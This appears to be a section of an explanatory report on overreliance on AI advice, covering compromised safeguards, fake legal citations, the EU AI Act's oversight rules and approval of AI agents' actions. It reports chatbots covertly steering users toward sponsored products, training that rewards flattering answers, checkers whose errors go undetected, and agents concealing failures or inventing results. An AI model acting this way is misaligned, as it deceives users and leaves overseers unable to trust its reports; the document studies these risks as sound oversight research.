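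The two pressures therefore favour different procedures. For an AI that reads scans and has a well-tested record, accidental errors are the main concern, and letting people outvote it could lead to deaths. When an AI recommends investments for a company that earns commission on them, its average accuracy is weak evidence that a particular recommendation is honest, so an independent judgment is more valuable. Automatic checks against outside records can help in both cases because they don't depend on the user's doubts or skill. But these checks only work where someone has recorded the relevant facts, so they can confirm a fund's fees but not whether it suits the customer.

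### When the safeguard is compromised

The reliability of a built-in safeguard depends on whoever built it. Suppose a company sells both a shopping assistant and a tool that checks its recommendations. The tool might catch 95% of accidental mistakes, such as wrong prices, yet approve every product the company wants to sell. It would do very well in tests, and customers who trusted it might check the recommendations less than before.

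Something like this happened on a small scale in the book experiment. Some of the books the chatbot had to promote carried a "Sponsored" label, which was meant to put people on guard. The chatbot sometimes described the sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance.

The live warnings in Smith and colleagues' experiment show why it is hard to build warnings that don't depend on the chatbot itself. The manipulative chatbot planned a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply, and the warnings came directly from that plan. The researchers had first tried to have another language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11. The human readers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49.

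The company that runs a chatbot is in the best position to warn users about manipulation but may have the least reason to. An outside monitor such as AI Watchdog, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues deliberately kept separate from the chatbot, is independent but has to guess the chatbot's aims from its words.

A check can also fail without anyone intending it. If the adviser and the checker use the same model, they will probably share many errors. Training could make this worse. A developer who repeatedly adjusts an adviser until it passes a particular check may end up with one whose remaining errors are those the check can't detect. (This is an inference from what happens with human judges. None of the experiments described here tested it.)

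These risks are the best argument for keeping some vigilance even where safeguards exist, because a company can't switch off its customers' judgment. But individual customers can't easily tell when they are being steered. In the book experiment, only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot openly promoted products, and 15% when it hid that it was promoting them.

Outsiders who compare many answers have a better chance of detecting covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that this persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so auditors could ask it the same questions at intervals and look for a change in slant. The auditors wouldn't need access to the company's instructions or training data. They could still miss persuasion aimed only at certain users, unless their accounts resembled those users' accounts.

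## Who has to provide the protection

When protection against wrong AI advice fails, the person blamed often isn't the one who could have prevented the error. For example, if a developer builds a chatbot that hides its sources and an employer leaves staff no time to look for them, the lawyer who signs a brief containing the chatbot's error still pays the fine.

A common principle in accident law places responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. With AI advice, who that is depends on the error. Users know the case in front of them, employers decide how much time and training users get, and developers control what appears on the screen. Regulators can compel any of the others to act, but they know least about the particular task.

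### Fines for false citations

Lawyers' false citations are a real-world test of individual responsibility backed by penalties. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case of the six invented decisions, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. Rule 11 of the American federal court rules makes lawyers responsible for what they sign, whatever tool produced it. According to a guide for law firms from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, an American Bar Association opinion says managing lawyers must also set clear policies on AI.

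The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. He linked to a database of the same name by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

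The table combines counts taken from the database on different dates and reported by eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
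| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The last column is more informative because a running total can only rise. Charlotin added cases much faster in the first half of 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace did not increase after that. Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers also rose, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

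These figures don't show that sanctions fail, because lawyers' use of AI has grown too. If three times as many filings involve AI and the share with invented material falls by half, the number of bad filings still rises by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, since better detection should also have uncovered more bad filings from earlier years. But courts seldom reopen old briefs to check their citations, so many early bad filings may never be found.

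Many of the people in the database were also not subject to professional discipline. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Even for lawyers, the penalties are often light. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

The count doesn't show that sanctions work, either. To find out, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of each year's filings. They could then see whether the share of filings that cite invented cases fell after courts began imposing sanctions, and whether it fell more among lawyers than among people representing themselves.

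In the meantime, penalties should help somewhat, because they give lawyers a motive to look up every citation. But they don't remind lawyers to check when they are busy, and they come long after the mistake, and only if somebody notices it.

### Who gets the blame

Courts have mostly punished individuals, even when others could have caught the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed his law firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. After learning that quotations in his brief didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not punish the firm.

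That outcome seems fair to a firm that tried to prevent the problem. But it also means a firm can protect itself by training its staff, whether or not the training prevents errors. If courts instead asked whether the firm had checked the brief before filing, firms would have more reason to install a check.

Blame can be hard to divide even among the lawyers on one case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over one brief, but sanctioned only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

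When a lawyer doesn't check AI output, other people can be harmed too. In a New York case, the lawyers who uncovered false citations did the checking that the filer should have done, and a judge later ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Clients may lose even more. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT invented police testimony. The court could fine the lawyer, but a fine does not help a client whose appeal has suffered.

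### What automatic citation checks can catch

If filing software checked citations automatically, lawyers would not have to remember to do it. Charlotin offers a citation-checking tool called Pelaikan. But lawyers make several kinds of citation error, and software can catch some much more easily than others. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common, followed by errors such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations.

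| Error | What a check would have to do |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look it up in a legal database |
| The quotation doesn't exist | Search the text of the decision |
| The brief misdescribes a real case | Read the case and judge what it means |
| The testimony doesn't exist | Search the record of the trial |

A simple lookup would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. It would have missed the errors in Brinsa's example, where all the cases were real, and the false testimony in New Mexico. If firms install only the lookup, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that someone can find only by reading the case. Lawyers who see that every citation has passed may be less inclined to do that reading.

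The output of research tools that draw on legal databases still needs a check afterwards. These tools retrieve real documents, but a language model writes the answer from them and can get it wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. A program that looks up each citation in the finished brief doesn't depend on the model having used its sources correctly.

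The same article mentions a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The rule leaves the checking to the filers. Courts could instead run the lookup themselves when a brief arrives, which would also protect people without lawyers, the largest group in the American data. Courts would first need to know how often the software wrongly flags a real case, since a false flag could cause someone with a sound argument to miss a deadline.

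### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both vigilance and built-in safeguards. It places duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. In July 2026, the EU weakened one of the main provisions on overreliance and delayed the others.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
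| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | 2 February 2025; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority | Same dates as Article 14 |

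Article 4 originally required companies to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires only measures to "support the development of AI literacy" and explicitly exempts companies from guaranteeing any particular level. The European Commission had wanted to remove the duty on companies altogether, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form. Given the mixed results of AI literacy training, the change may weaken protection less than it seems to, because a company could have met the old duty with a lesson that made staff more doubtful of AI output without making them better at telling when it was wrong.

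Article 14 will apply from December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Both dates are later than originally planned. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems in the EU are high-risk, so Article 14 won't cover most AI advice.

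The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a call for vigilance. Providers can build protective measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The law therefore encourages built-in safeguards but lets providers leave much of the work to deployers.

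One clause requires a check even when nobody suspects an error. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on camera, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Both people may also see the AI's match before they judge, so they could make the same mistake for the same reason.

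Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find that it explicitly gives only providers the duty to address automation bias, although deployers control many of the causes, including workload and training. They argue that Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will think they can meet their duty under Article 14 just by giving overseers a notice that automation bias exists. Research on debiasing gives little reason to expect such a notice to help much. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the article as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because it requires effective oversight.

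But that reading would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision seldom proves automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. A court would probably have to ask experts to review the working conditions and the records. Timestamps might show, for example, that an overseer approved each case within seconds.

Sometimes it isn't clear which decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The provider's rule is that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Here it is 75%, which breaks the rule, but an overseer could reasonably consider the selection fair because the numbers are so small. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise concludes that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover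 effective oversight.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency to reject an algorithm's advice too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could therefore try to comply by making overseers reject more advice, whether or not it is correct. The extra errors from such blanket scepticism would harm the people whose cases the overseers decide.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

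Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made a more basic objection before the Act became law. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
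2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably, and that training and better design help only to a limited extent.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. When it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline worker who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes replacing this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This moves the effort from an official with a full caseload to an institution that can spend months on the question.

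One reply to Green is that oversight can work under the right conditions, and Sterz and colleagues set out four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). An overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the system and the case, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. This list is useful to an employer, but it doesn't fully answer Green, because people in experiments most often fail to meet the second condition, and an employer can't give someone the necessary knowledge just by appointing them.

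Another reply to Green concerns what the law requires. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 with an older EU data protection rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to satisfy the older rule by having somebody approve every decision without looking. That should not satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight. The paper argues that somebody who monitors a system and can intervene when necessary may protect people better than somebody who nominally approves each case. This answers Green only if regulators can tell whether oversight is effective, which is the difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier describe.

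In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists did better with AI, which is some evidence against a sweeping version of Green's second step. But they were specialists using a procedure that researchers were carefully testing, so the trial supports Green's demand for evidence as much as it supports human oversight. Many officials work in much worse conditions, and overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

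### Developers' incentives

Developers are often in the best position to prevent overreliance, because one change to an interface reaches every user. But they also have reasons not to make that change, since people tend to dislike friction, even when it improves their decisions, and they like agreeable answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred flattering chatbots to less flattering ones and trusted them more. In a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

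Such ratings matter because developers use them to judge and train their models. A tired user may approve a confident summary without reading it closely. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more summaries of the same kind. This can happen whenever developers want well-checked work but measure approval. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody has to intend it, but they haven't shown that it is happening in any particular product.

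The usual disclaimer leaves users to guard against overreliance themselves. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers tell people to double-check answers while giving them almost none of the tools they need. A disclaimer also costs the developer almost nothing, whereas a feature that slows people down may drive customers away.

Business customers, however, could press vendors for better safeguards. A hospital or law firm pays for its employees' mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a tool with good checks and can ask for them in a contract. Someone using a free chatbot at home can't negotiate. Legal liability might help, but the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 without a replacement. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that until late 2027, only contracts will settle whether human oversight of a high-risk system is real.

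Some companies have tried to address the problem voluntarily. Microsoft published Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil's *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (2025) to guide its product teams. It begins with questions about what overreliance would look like in a particular product. It then sets three design goals, with strategies, examples and questions for testing the result with users.

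This approach sensibly treats overreliance as a property of the product and not just a failing of its users. But Microsoft's summary gives no figures on whether people accept fewer wrong answers when they use products built this way. Most of the experiments on warnings and forcing also used interfaces that researchers had built for the study. Developers could run much larger tests by giving a new safeguard to a random half of their users. To make these tests informative, they would have to count rejected right answers as well as accepted wrong ones, and publish the results even when the safeguard failed.

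### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and often asks the user to approve some of them. This check is built in, since the agent can't continue without an answer, but it still relies on the user to judge whether each request is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the standard models of human oversight assume a simpler system that gives a person one output to consider.

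Mitchell and colleagues argue that approval becomes a weaker check as agents do more. Users who face one request after another stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. If an agent asks for 40 approvals in an hour and each takes two minutes to consider properly, the user needs 80 minutes to check an hour's work. Harmful requests will usually also be rare, which makes them easier to miss.

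Small risks add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious mistake. Without any checks, the chance of at least one serious mistake is about 40%. A user who catches 70% of them cuts this to 14%, but a tired user who catches 20% cuts it only to 33%.

Individual steps can also look reasonable when the overall plan is not. Users may have only the agent's own description of what it is doing, and agents sometimes conceal failures or invent results. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the agent deletes the wrong files, the user may find out too late to stop it.

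Users who ask an agent to finish a job also have a reason to approve its next step too readily, because that is the quickest way to get the job done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having someone who doesn't benefit from the approval do the review, at least for important actions.

They expect critics to reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for people to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while the task is still under way. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They base their argument on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and report no new experiment on agents.

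Many of their proposals reduce the number of decisions users have to make. A developer can limit what an agent may do without permission, group related actions into one review, and have software check whatever doesn't require human judgment. Their sources on approval fatigue include Anthropic's description of a mode for its coding agent that the company calls "a safer way to skip permissions". Fewer requests could leave users more attention for the important ones, if the software stops the right actions.

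Employers are responsible for other measures, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular periods of work without AI. They can also test reviewers with planted errors, or look for approvals that get faster while the work gets harder. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their behaviour to the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks the time spent on each approval can leave the window open for longer.
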